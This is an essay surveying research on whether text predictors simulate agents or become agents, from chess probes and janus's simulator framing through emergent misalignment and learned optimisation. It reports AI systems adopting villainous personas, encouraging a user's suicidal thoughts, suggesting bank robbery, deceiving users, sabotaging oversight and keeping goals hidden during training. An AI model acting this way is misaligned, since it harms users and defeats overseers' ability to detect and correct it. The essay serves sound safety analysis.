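Andreas ran a small experiment on predicting text from simulated writers, which are closer to real authors than a hidden Markov model is. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of writers, one believing a set of claims A, another believing a different set B, and a third believing everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten claims each, with no names attached, and trained a small recurrent network to predict them.

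After five claims, a linear probe on the network's activity identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A articles, 89% of what it wrote was consistent with an A author. The encyclopedia contradicted itself, and so did the network from one article to the next. Andreas concludes that the network had no beliefs about the world the encyclopedia described, although it could write like somebody who did.

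He also collects similar findings from networks trained on real text. In one, trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings, the value of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. In another study, researchers edited a model's internal representation of a laboratory beaker from full to empty, and the model stopped writing instructions to pour it out.

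Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied something closer to a person's ability. He trained a network with 50 million parameters on 16 million human chess games, one character at a time, without giving it the rules. 99.8% of its moves were legal. By the tenth turn, none of 100 sampled games matched a game in the training data, so it wasn't repeating memorized games. A linear probe of the network's activations identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy.

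Another probe judged whether White was a weak player (rated below 1550) or a strong one (above 2050). It was right 90.5% of the time, against 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network of the same design. The second figure shows how much the probe could get from the moves without any learning by the network. The large improvement over it suggests that the trained network had learned to represent skill, and the interventions support this. Karvonen found a direction for skill by taking the difference between the network's average activity in strong players' games and in weak players' games. Subtracting such a direction cut the network's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it raised the rate only slightly, to 72.3%.

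Adding skill helped much more after 20 random opening moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, so the network could play better than it did by default. Karvonen suggests that it predicted bad moves because a game with a senseless opening looks like one between bad players. Codex similarly writes worse code after a buggy prompt.

These experiments are good evidence that predictors represent some features of authors and players. The evidence that they represent goals is weaker. All chess players are trying to win, so Karvonen's probe measured how well players pursue a goal they all share. For desires, Andreas cites the success of TruthfulQA's truthful prompt, which described a careful Professor Smith, as evidence that the model can simulate an author who wants to inform. But the prompt seems mainly to have produced more non-committal answers, which fit an author who wants to avoid mistakes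 just as well.

Text often involves several people at once. Ehrlich and colleagues trained small transformers on automata that respond to each other, and found a belief state for each automaton in a separate part of the network's activity. Replacing the belief about one automaton moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to the right answer for the new belief, though this did not work for every process they tried.

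For the automata tested, a network needs $8N$ dimensions to store beliefs about $N$ agents separately and $9^N - 1$ to store every combination. For five agents, that is 40 against 59,048, and the trained networks stayed close to the smaller number. The saving partly depended on seeing the agents' actions. In another process with two agents, hiding either one's actions raised the requirement from 8 dimensions to about 22, because the observer could no longer separate the two beliefs. Human text leaves out most of what people do, so beliefs about them may be much harder to separate.

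### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Representing somebody's skill or opinion is not the same as simulating that person's reasoning. The closest evidence of such simulation comes from poetry. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it writes the line leading to it. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" already present at the end of the first line. When they suppressed that activity, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead.

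Training on prediction can reward this kind of planning. A human poet who has "rabbit" in mind will choose earlier words that lead up to it, so a network that can guess the rhyme will predict those words better. The network can look ahead to improve its prediction of each token without choosing any token for its effect on later ones. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so the experiment does not show how much of the planning came from training on prediction alone.

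The network did part of what a poet does, in roughly the same order. This is more than tracking, but it falls well short of simulating a poet. A poet might reject "rabbit" because the poem is about a funeral, or because a rival has just used the word, and the experiment doesn't show whether anything like this happened in the network.

### Simulators and the agents they simulate

The most influential account of this came in 2022 from a writer known as janus, who described a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. The model relates to these characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to people. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, but the failure is the student's. Likewise, if a character gives a stupid answer or plans a robbery, the stupidity or the plan belongs to the character rather than the model.

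Janus's main claim about goals, the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents pursuing any goals with any degree of skill, up to the limits of the model's own power. The name adapts that of the orthogonality thesis, an older claim in AI safety that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Hubinger and colleagues think Janus's thesis is basically right, and their hopes for conditioning rest partly on it, because it means a user can steer a predictor towards very different kinds of author.

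Andreas's encyclopedia is a small example of the thesis, since one network generated text for all three kinds of author. Karvonen likewise made his chess network play better or worse by adjusting it. But the thesis covers only what a predictor *can* simulate, not which agents ordinary prompts will produce or whether they would be dangerous. It also rests on the assumption that training has produced a network that only predicts.

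The comparison with physics is also imperfect because a page of text leaves out nearly everything about its author, whereas the present state of a physical system contains what the laws need to produce the next one. The network has to infer the rest, and sampling then fixes some of its guesses in the text. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the loop draws the word "sentient", the likely continuation is now one written by someone who believes that rutabagas have feelings. No such author existed in the network beforehand. The random draw introduced the belief, and the text that follows has to be consistent with it.

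Yudkowsky rejected the word "simulator" at the end of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Someone predicting how a flint hand-axe will chip does not mostly work by behaving like a hand-axe, and he saw no reason to think that predicting a person mostly works by being like that person. A commenter thought both descriptions were right, because the network alone is a predictor and the network plus the sampling loop is a simulator. This is a sensible use of the words, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point, because a network can produce text that shows a character thinking by a process quite different from the character's thinking.

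The commenter who had objected that networks have limited resources also gave a reason to expect some resemblance between a network's reasoning and a person's. The simplest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to go through the same process that produced them. Random errors aren't worth predicting, because that would take an absurd amount of detail about the person. On this view, a network of limited size would copy human reasoning where that took few resources and use averages elsewhere.

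### How little of an agent will do

Log loss rewards accurate predictions however the network makes them, and crude rules can be quite accurate. In the walker example, on a long street, a predictor that ignores the walker has an average loss of 0.69 per step, and one given the goal has a loss of 0.33. A rule that uses only the last step, and gives an 82% chance to another step the same way, has a loss of 0.47. It achieves about 60% of the possible improvement without any running estimate of the goal. A rule that uses the last three steps achieves about 89%.

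So a network can predict text well on average while having a poor model of the person who wrote it. Andreas opens with a passage generated by a version of GPT-3, in which the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, and then says her mother always made it for her when she was a child. Each sentence is likely by itself, but no coherent author would have written both. Newer models rarely make mistakes this obvious, but the improvement could have come from better shortcuts, better models of authors, or both.

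The fixed amount of computation per token also limits how much reasoning a network can simulate at once. Andreas points out that standard planning methods search through branching possibilities for as long as necessary, which a network can't in general do in a single step. A network is therefore most likely to simulate someone's reasoning where the text spells it out.

This matters because the better prompts for hard problems call for that kind of text. Solving a problem through a simulated scientist probably requires modelling the science in much more detail than the scientist. Knowing roughly what the author wants helps a lot in predicting a sales letter, but very little in predicting a fusion researcher's notebook, since nearly every such researcher wants the reactor to work. The next entry depends on whether an argument about the magnetic field is sound. To write a useful entry, the network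 would have to do some of the physics, or something equivalent. It would not have to simulate the researcher's ambition or fear of losing a grant, except where these affected what the researcher wrote.

Hubinger and colleagues object instead to the idea that the network models one author at a time. They think this becomes implausible as networks get larger, because what a person writes depends heavily on their surroundings. A diplomat's telegram, for example, depends on what the other government has just done, so predicting it accurately requires some model of that government too. The fifth step of the argument should therefore say that the network contains a model of a world that includes authors. That model would also include many agents who never write anything, and things that aren't agents, such as bridges and epidemics.

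### From agents to world models

A recent theorem sounds as if it settles the matter, but it runs in the other direction. *General agents contain world models* (2025) starts with an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals nearly as well as possible. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must satisfy

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \geq (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

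where $\pi$ stands for any possible way of behaving and $\delta$ is a small number. As Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates the result, anyone could approximately reconstruct the agent's environment by questioning the agent, without looking inside it. Roughly, if an agent may aim for either of two outcomes and reliably picks the one it is more likely to reach, its choices reveal which one that is. With enough such choices, an observer can work out how the environment behaves.

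The original proof covered only agents that never act at random and can see their whole environment. Cifuentes removes both assumptions and also shows that somewhat less general agents must contain a world model. This makes the theorem more relevant to systems built on language models, which usually sample at random and have access only to what is in the prompt.

According to the theorem, competent agents need world models, but that is no reason to think that anything with a world model is an agent. A weather forecasting program contains a detailed model of the atmosphere but doesn't try to change the weather. Similarly, evidence that a text predictor represents chess boards, authors or the state of a beaker is not evidence that it has goals.

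The theorem does have a consequence for simulated agents. Suppose a user could give a character in generated text one goal after another, and the character nearly always chose about as well as possible. The character's choices would then contain enough information to reconstruct its environment, and that information could come only from the prompt and the network. A network that knows little about fusion can easily write a fusion engineer whom the other characters consider brilliant, but the reactor that engineer designs won't work.

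## Could a simulated agent be misaligned and do harm?

A simulated fusion engineer can't draw on more knowledge of fusion than the network contains. The same limit applies to a simulated saboteur, but sabotage usually takes less knowledge than design. Anyone who could understand a good reactor design could spoil it by changing the grade of steel in one wall, and the owner might not find out for years.

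A simulated character can do harm outside the text only if the model predicts a character who wants something harmful, the model can write what that character would write, and a person or program acts on the result. The model needs no goal of its own, because an accurate prediction of what a liar would say still gives the reader a lie. Harmful characters matter most when nobody asked for them, since someone who prompts for a villain knows what to expect.

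### When an AI is the likeliest author

A request for exceptional work could lead a predictor to simulate an AI rather than a person. Hubinger and colleagues point out that in 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by humans, while by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. In any field where AI overtakes people, high quality becomes evidence that an AI did the work. This may be happening in research mathematics, now that OpenAI has published hundreds of manuscripts by one model. A prompt that introduces a brilliant proof could therefore lead a predictor to simulate an AI mathematician. That AI might be misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with what the people responsible for it want.

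This is ordinary conditioning, with the kind of author as the hidden state:

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{human} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{human})} \times \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}$$

Suppose AIs write 1% of texts but are 1,000 times likelier than people to produce one this good. The odds of an AI author are then 1,000 × 1/99, or about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of quality, with one AI in ten assumed to be misaligned.

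| How much likelier an AI is to write this well | Chance that the author is an AI | Chance that the author is a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 times | 9% | 0.9% |
| 100 times | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 times | 99% | 10% |

So asking for more raises the risk, though here it levels off at 10%, because misaligned AIs are no more likely than other AIs to write the document. Some requests can push the risk higher. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of asking for a full solution to the alignment problem within a year. People are very unlikely to find one that fast, but a deceptive AI might publish a false one to manipulate its readers. If misaligned AIs published such documents ten times as often as other AIs did, they would write 53% of the AI-written ones.

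A model could simulate a misaligned superintelligence even if its training text contained nothing written by one. A good predictor gives some probability to the existence of such systems, and an astonishing document raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict malign superintelligences before any exist. A weaker model would get the superintelligence's words wrong, but they don't find this very reassuring. They compare the model to a human researcher who does his best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. It would be foolish to trust his advice even though he has only human abilities.

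They also found a harmless example of a model attributing text to an AI. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article called "The future of AI" and ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer." When they asked for the author right after the title, before any of the article's text, the model gave the name "Sophia" instead. The article's prose may have led the model to predict an AI author. But this model had been post-trained, which could have made it more likely to mention AI.

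The argument about who the author is seems probabilistically sound to me, but a misaligned author doesn't always write harmful text.

A misaligned AI still plays good chess moves if its goal is to win, and still writes a valid proof if it needs a referee to accept the proof. The danger is greatest when readers can't check what the AI writes and the AI would gain from their mistakes, as with advice on how to control AI.

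### Asking for an older, more human or less ambitious author

A user can try to write a prompt that makes an AI author unlikely. If the prompt dates the document to a time when AIs wrote one text in 100,000 instead of one in 100, the same thousandfold advantage raises the probability of an AI author to only 1%. This works best with a model trained only on older text, though such a model would know less. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model trained on newer text might treat a prompt about an alternative past as fiction, or as a sign that somebody had tampered with the records.

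Users could also describe events that would have held AI back, such as a solar flare or the destruction of the factories that make computer chips. Hubinger and colleagues consider a nuclear war that leaves a few safety researchers free to work for decades without competition from AI. But each unlikely event in the prompt makes it relatively more likely that the evidence was faked. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 that a malign superintelligence already exists and can fake anything the user might observe. If the prompt describes events that would otherwise have a probability of one in a million, the faked version is about 100 times as likely as the real one. Describing a larger, less likely disaster would raise that ratio.

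Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns to predict only human authors. The filter would have to be nearly perfect, since even a few AI texts would teach the model that AI authors are possible. Nobody knows how to make sure that a network learns the intended rule, in this case to predict only human authors. A malign superintelligence could also persuade people to write what it wanted, and that text would be harmful even though a human wrote it.

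Splitting the work into many short, modest projects keeps each prompt plausible. But users can't feed the results of one project into the next, because a year of research that appears overnight looks even more like the work of an AI. More projects also mean more chances of simulating a bad author. If each project has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of this, a user who runs several thousand should expect a few bad authors.

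The remaining remedy is to ask the model for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing increasingly ambitious prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since more ambitious prompts would then add risk without adding ability. They don't think conditioning can safely produce anything beyond what some conceivable group of people could do. They hope to get work that very capable people could do in perhaps five years under ideal conditions, which would still be enough to solve many open problems.

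They also admit that the model's predictions are probably safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely in the world it predicts, but dangerous if such AIs are likely. Without remedies that work, conditioning would therefore be safe mainly in worlds that would have been safe without it.

### Reasoners inside a hypothesis

An older and stranger argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more, and it loses that weight if it contradicts the data. These starting weights are the predictor's prior, its probabilities before it sees any evidence. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior might be malign, and Mark Xu explained the argument at greater length in 2020.

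Some short programs describe whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might develop in a few of them. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere relies on Solomonoff induction for important decisions. They could then choose an easily specified place in their universe and write the data they expect the predictor to receive in that place. A program that runs their universe and outputs what is written there would predict the data correctly until the beings wrote something else to influence a decision.

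The correct program describes our universe and the location of the camera or other instrument that collects the data. It should outweigh the beings' program if it is shorter. Christiano and Xu argued that it might not be shorter, because specifying one instrument in a huge universe takes many bits, whereas the beings can concentrate on the data streams that matter most. If their program were ten bits shorter, it would have 1,024 times the weight of the correct one, and the predictor would nearly always follow it at the crucial moment.

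The most practical reply is that a language model does far too little calculation per token to run a universe until a civilisation appears. Solomonoff induction allows each program unlimited time, and no computer can carry it out. A prior that also penalised slow programs would give much less weight to hypotheses that require simulating a universe. The usual answer is that the network could reason about the beings without simulating them, as Christiano and Xu did. But the beings would have much less control over a prediction if the network could only guess roughly what they want.

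Another reply is that each such program can cause only one false prediction, because the next piece of data contradicts it and the program loses its weight. This limits the number of errors, though one could be enough if it concerned something irreversible. A third reply is that log loss doesn't reward a network for using capacity to simulate the beings, because their program makes the same predictions on the training data as the correct program.

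Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar argument, which they call anthropic capture. A future AI might run many simulations of a predictor to influence it, and the predictor might then assign a high probability to being in one of them. They say a model is vulnerable to this if it considers any possible source of its data, but not if it has learned how its training text was physically collected. They hope training won't produce the vulnerable kind, but they note that a network with a very general method of searching for explanations would consider simulations as a side effect. They doubt that better prompts could fix this, because a simulation could contain anything the prompt describes.

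No experiment has shown this kind of capture in a trained network. The computational limits make the original version implausible for current models, and the remaining version looks much like the problem of the AI author.

### Sydney and the Waluigi effect

A conversation can also begin with a helpful character and end with a different one. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns.

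A few weeks later, the writer Cleo Nardo offered an explanation called the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. A detailed description of a helpful character also nearly describes its opposite, because only the intentions differ. Stories also often introduce a rule so that somebody can break it. Finally, a villain can pretend to be helpful for a long time, but a sincere helper would never pretend to be a villain, so one cruel remark reveals a villain and no number of kind remarks can rule one out. Nardo concluded that long conversations would tend to end with the model playing the villain.

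Nardo's conclusion doesn't follow if the character's intentions are fixed from the start. Suppose the model gives a 5% probability to a hidden villain, who has a 10% chance of revealing himself on each turn. After 20 kind turns, that probability falls to about 0.6%, and the chance that the villain ever appears is at most 5%, however long the conversation lasts. The conclusion requires characters who change. If a sincere helper has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt on each turn and never reforms, the chance that it is corrupt after 50 turns is about 40%.

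*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions the television series *Breaking Bad*, in which a character becomes corrupt, as the kind of story a model might be continuing. The assistant in such a story would be sincerely helpful at first and wouldn't be planning to become corrupt. Studying its intentions would give no warning, because the decline would come from the plot.

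The best measurements of how models change character come from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They prompted three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from editor to leviathan, and recorded the models' internal activity. In all three, the main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the usual assistant. Consultants and reviewers were at the assistant end, and bards and ghosts were near the other.

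Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of topic. The three models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one example, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

The pattern gives little support to the idea of a trap, in which a model's earlier position should strongly affect its next one. The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. However, the latest message partly reflects the earlier conversation,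 so the test doesn't fully separate the effects of the two.

A model can also move away from the assistant without becoming harmful. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and the other models a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. Distance from the assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

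Limiting how far the internal activity could move along the scale cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This is useful for chatbots, but it would be an odd fix for a pure predictor, which is supposed to simulate many kinds of author.

The scale seems to exist before post-training creates the assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the same role-playing answers through the base version of Gemma and found nearly the same main differences between roles. When they pushed the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" by describing supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant. Post-training therefore seems to have built the assistant largely out of helpful human characters that the base model could already simulate. These experiments tested what base models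 represent, and they don't show that a base model would drift during a long document.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a later case, in which xAI's Grok chatbot for a brief period sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. The Sydney and Grok cases are evidence that a commercial chatbot can take on an unwanted character, but they don't show which of several possible causes was responsible. Both systems had also been through post-training.

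### How bad code can select a bad character

A model can also take on a harmful character after learning one narrow bad habit. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, both post-trained models. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

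The educational control matters because it kept the code equally insecure and changed only the evidence about the person writing it. Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of character would give this answer to this request. Someone who secretly adds security flaws to a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, while someone who writes insecure code requested for a class is being helpful. Training on the secretly flawed code makes a malicious or careless character more likely in every conversation. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which encourages bullying, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which encourages acting.

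*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. For each subject, the researchers wrote 6,000 requests with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. They tested the trained models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers as misaligned only if they were malicious, illegal or unethical. Both kinds of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

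Wang and colleagues got the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so damage to safety training can't be the whole explanation. They also got it by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number, it contains far less information than a written example, which suggests that the network could already produce the harmful character easily. A "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

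To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's activity into features. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's original training, so its features would reflect what the model had learned from prediction. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then increased each one in the original GPT-4o. The most influential feature responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

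In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public parameters. Increasing a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

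These studies support the idea that a predictor learns to imitate villains from its training text and that later training can make one of them its default character. They are weaker evidence about how a prompt affects a base model, because Wang and colleagues only trained models that had already been through post-training. But Marks and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same internal features explained changes of character from both training and prompts. A prompt full of bad code might therefore lead a base model to imitate a malicious programmer, and not just a careless one as Codex seemed to.

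The simulated villain was also easy to notice and remove. Increasing the main feature produced a comically evil character, and training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Changes that tests miss are more worrying. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although they deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often than before that training.

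### Stories about misaligned AI

The table of AI authors used an assumed rate of one misaligned AI in ten. A real predictor's estimate of that rate depends on the writing about AI it was trained on, and much of that is fiction about machines that turn on people, or research about how they might. Marks and colleagues give an example from Claude Opus 4, a post-trained model. They started its reasoning with a partial sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock example of a bad goal in writing about AI, and they think post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

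In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing matters by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text with most writing about AI removed, including stories about evil machines. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

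They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned choice. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first column of results below, but not like those in the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
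| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had much more effect than the bad ones, and only the good examples changed the answers in situations that the documents hadn't covered. Random choices would be misaligned half the time, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had little preference either way. The results are therefore better evidence that stories about good AIs help than that ordinary web text gives a model a strong preference for misaligned choices.

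After post-training, and with a prompt that told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%. But the model trained with bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour that it represents clearly. Adding the bad examples late in the original training did increase misaligned choices, and the increase lasted through post-training. Tice and colleagues did only one training run for each kind of text, and their models were far too small to carry out a real plot.

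This is fairly good news for someone who wants to use a base model, because the developer can change how the model predicts AIs will behave by changing its training data, without giving the network any goal. It wouldn't prevent every problem in this section, since Tice and colleagues found that the good examples did not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

Post-training may also bias a model's predictions toward the assistant's preferences, even in text the assistant isn't writing. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually prefers and a harmful one, then let the model complete the user's sentence. In one version, heads meant the preferred task, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The base model typically gave each result about 50%, as an accurate predictor should, so anyone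 who wants unbiased predictions has a reason to use the base model. The assistant's traits might be affecting how the model writes other characters, or the network itself might have preferences. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence settles which explanation is right.

### What a character can do from inside a text

A character in generated text is more limited than a person or a robot. It lasts only as long as the text, it can affect the world only through what somebody does with the output, and it can't be more capable than the network that predicts it.

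The first limit fails when text is saved or reused. A user can save a conversation and continue it later, or recreate nearly the same character with the same prompt. Software can give a model notes from earlier sessions, and a character could leave instructions in them for its successors. Published text can also end up in the training data of later models, as writing about AI already does.

A character's lack of access protects people only while they treat its output with suspicion. The insecure code in the experiment by Betley and colleagues would be harmless in a text file but dangerous if someone ran it on a bank's server. If a scaffold runs whatever code the model writes, the character has as much access as the scaffold. A character can also do harm without any software if a reader trusts its bad advice, as could have happened with the suicidal user in Lu and colleagues' example.

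A simulated character's limited ability protects the reader less when the character's task is easier than the reader's. For example, adding one deliberate fault to a reactor design can be easier than finding it. A network that knows more than its reader could also simulate a saboteur who knows more than the reader, even if neither is close to superintelligent. A checker such as Lean can help against sabotage as well as honest mistakes because it doesn't depend on the author's good faith, though the author of a valid proof could still mislead readers in the explanation around it.

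Simulated humans can cause trouble too. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that makes decisions by simulating interviews with a successful executive such as Bill Gates. If the questions made it obvious that someone was using his answers to run a company, the simulated Gates might conclude that he was in a simulation, and nobody knows what he would do then. The model might instead predict that he wouldn't notice, or that he would notice and carry on. The risk depends on how strange the prompt is, so more ordinary questions should reduce it.

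Nick Bostrom raised a separate worry in *Superintelligence*, that the characters themselves might suffer. A computer that simulated people in enough detail for them to be conscious could wrong enormous numbers of them by hurting them or by deleting them afterward. He called this mind crime. Nobody knows whether a text predictor could simulate anyone in that much detail. Marks and colleagues consider it plausible but highly uncertain that AIs have conscious experiences or moral status.

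## Could training for prediction make the network itself an agent?

A simulated villain appears only in some texts, and a careful prompt might keep it out. But prompting would not remove a goal of the network itself, because the same network answers every prompt.

Suppose three networks all give "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is". The first calculates how such text tends to continue. The second has the goal of a low log loss, and outputs 0.8 to achieve it. The third has the goal of filling the world with paperclips, and predicts well only because training would otherwise change that goal. Nobody could tell these networks apart by their loss on the training text, but the second and third would behave differently if a better way to reach their goals became available. The second might choose outputs that made the world easier to predict. The third would stop predicting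 accurately as soon as accuracy no longer served its goal. To use a predictor as a tool, we need the first kind of network.

### How a network could learn to search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the standard account of how a network could acquire a goal that nobody gave it. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or actions for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Many trained networks may be like bottle caps, since training does the searching and the network then applies the rules of thumb encoded in its parameters. But training could also find parameters that make the network run a search of its own, which is called learned optimisation.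 The objective of that search would be whichever one happened to work well in training.

A simple model in the paper suggests when this would pay. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of candidates. If training can apply $P$ bits in total, and spends $f(x)$ of them on building a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits to any task, then each of $N$ unrelated tasks gets

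$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has 1,000 bits available, and that a search procedure worth 10 bits per task takes up 500 of them, leaving the rest for rules of thumb. With ten tasks, rules alone provide 100 bits per task, while search plus the remaining rules provides 60. With a thousand tasks, rules alone provide 1 bit per task, and the combination provides 10.5. The paper acknowledges that its model makes many questionable assumptions, but human writing does contain a great many different tasks.

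The network learns to predict writing by people, who search for ways to get what they want. The 2019 paper suggests that a network able to reason about people's planning could probably reuse that machinery to plan for itself. However, a language model does a limited amount of calculation per token, and according to the paper, limits on computing time should favour ready-made rules over search. Room to store intermediate results favours search, and writing out its reasoning gives a model some of that room.

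A search inside a predictor doesn't necessarily make it an agent. A network predicting a grandmaster's chess game might search for strong moves, because grandmasters tend to play them. It would use the results only to set probabilities, and would give a high probability to a blunder if the player were a beginner. It would become an agent if it started to choose its outputs to achieve the search's objective. In their later work on conditioning, Hubinger and colleagues thought that training, especially on rewards, might make this change fairly easily once a network could search. They also raised the possibility that a predictor looking for an algorithm to solve part of a problem might find and run one that had a bad goal. A pure predictor would have no reason to avoid this, unlike an agent with good goals.

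A network's good performance in training doesn't show which kind it is. Hubinger illustrated this on the podcast AXRP with a program that learns to solve mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The program could have learned to head for the exit or for the arrow, and nobody can tell which until they put the arrow somewhere else. So the question is which kind of network is most likely to result from training.

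### What training on finished text rewards

Training on existing text rewards only prediction, because the network's outputs don't affect what it sees next. This point, which janus stressed, is the best reason to expect the network to be a plain predictor.

Suppose that half of the documents with a certain opening continue with the minutes of a meeting and half with a poem. The network's total loss would be 10 on the rest of the minutes and 100 on the rest of the poem, because poems are harder to predict. A network that aimed for a low total loss might therefore give the minutes a probability of 90%. But a poem would still follow half the time, so the exaggeration would raise the average loss at the fork by about 0.5 without reducing the loss on the rest of the document. Training would favor the exaggeration only if the network's output decided which continuation came next and training rewarded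 a low total loss. The average loss on the rest of the document would then fall from 55 to 19.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this kind of training consequence-blind. The essay distinguishes this from other kinds of myopia, some of which language models don't have. To choose between "a" and "an", for example, a network has to anticipate the next word. Training also shapes the network's calculations for accuracy over the whole passage, so the network may predict the current token slightly less accurately if its calculations there help it predict later ones. But it does this by preparing information for its own later use, and training doesn't reward it for changing the text.

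The argument has two limits. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, it breaks down when developers train on AI-generated text, because the training data then depend partly on what models do. The second limit applies even to a model trained only on old books. Training on fixed text doesn't reward a goal of influencing the world, but it also can't penalise a goal that never changes the network's predictions in training, so the paperclip network would keep its goal.

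### A goal that hides during training

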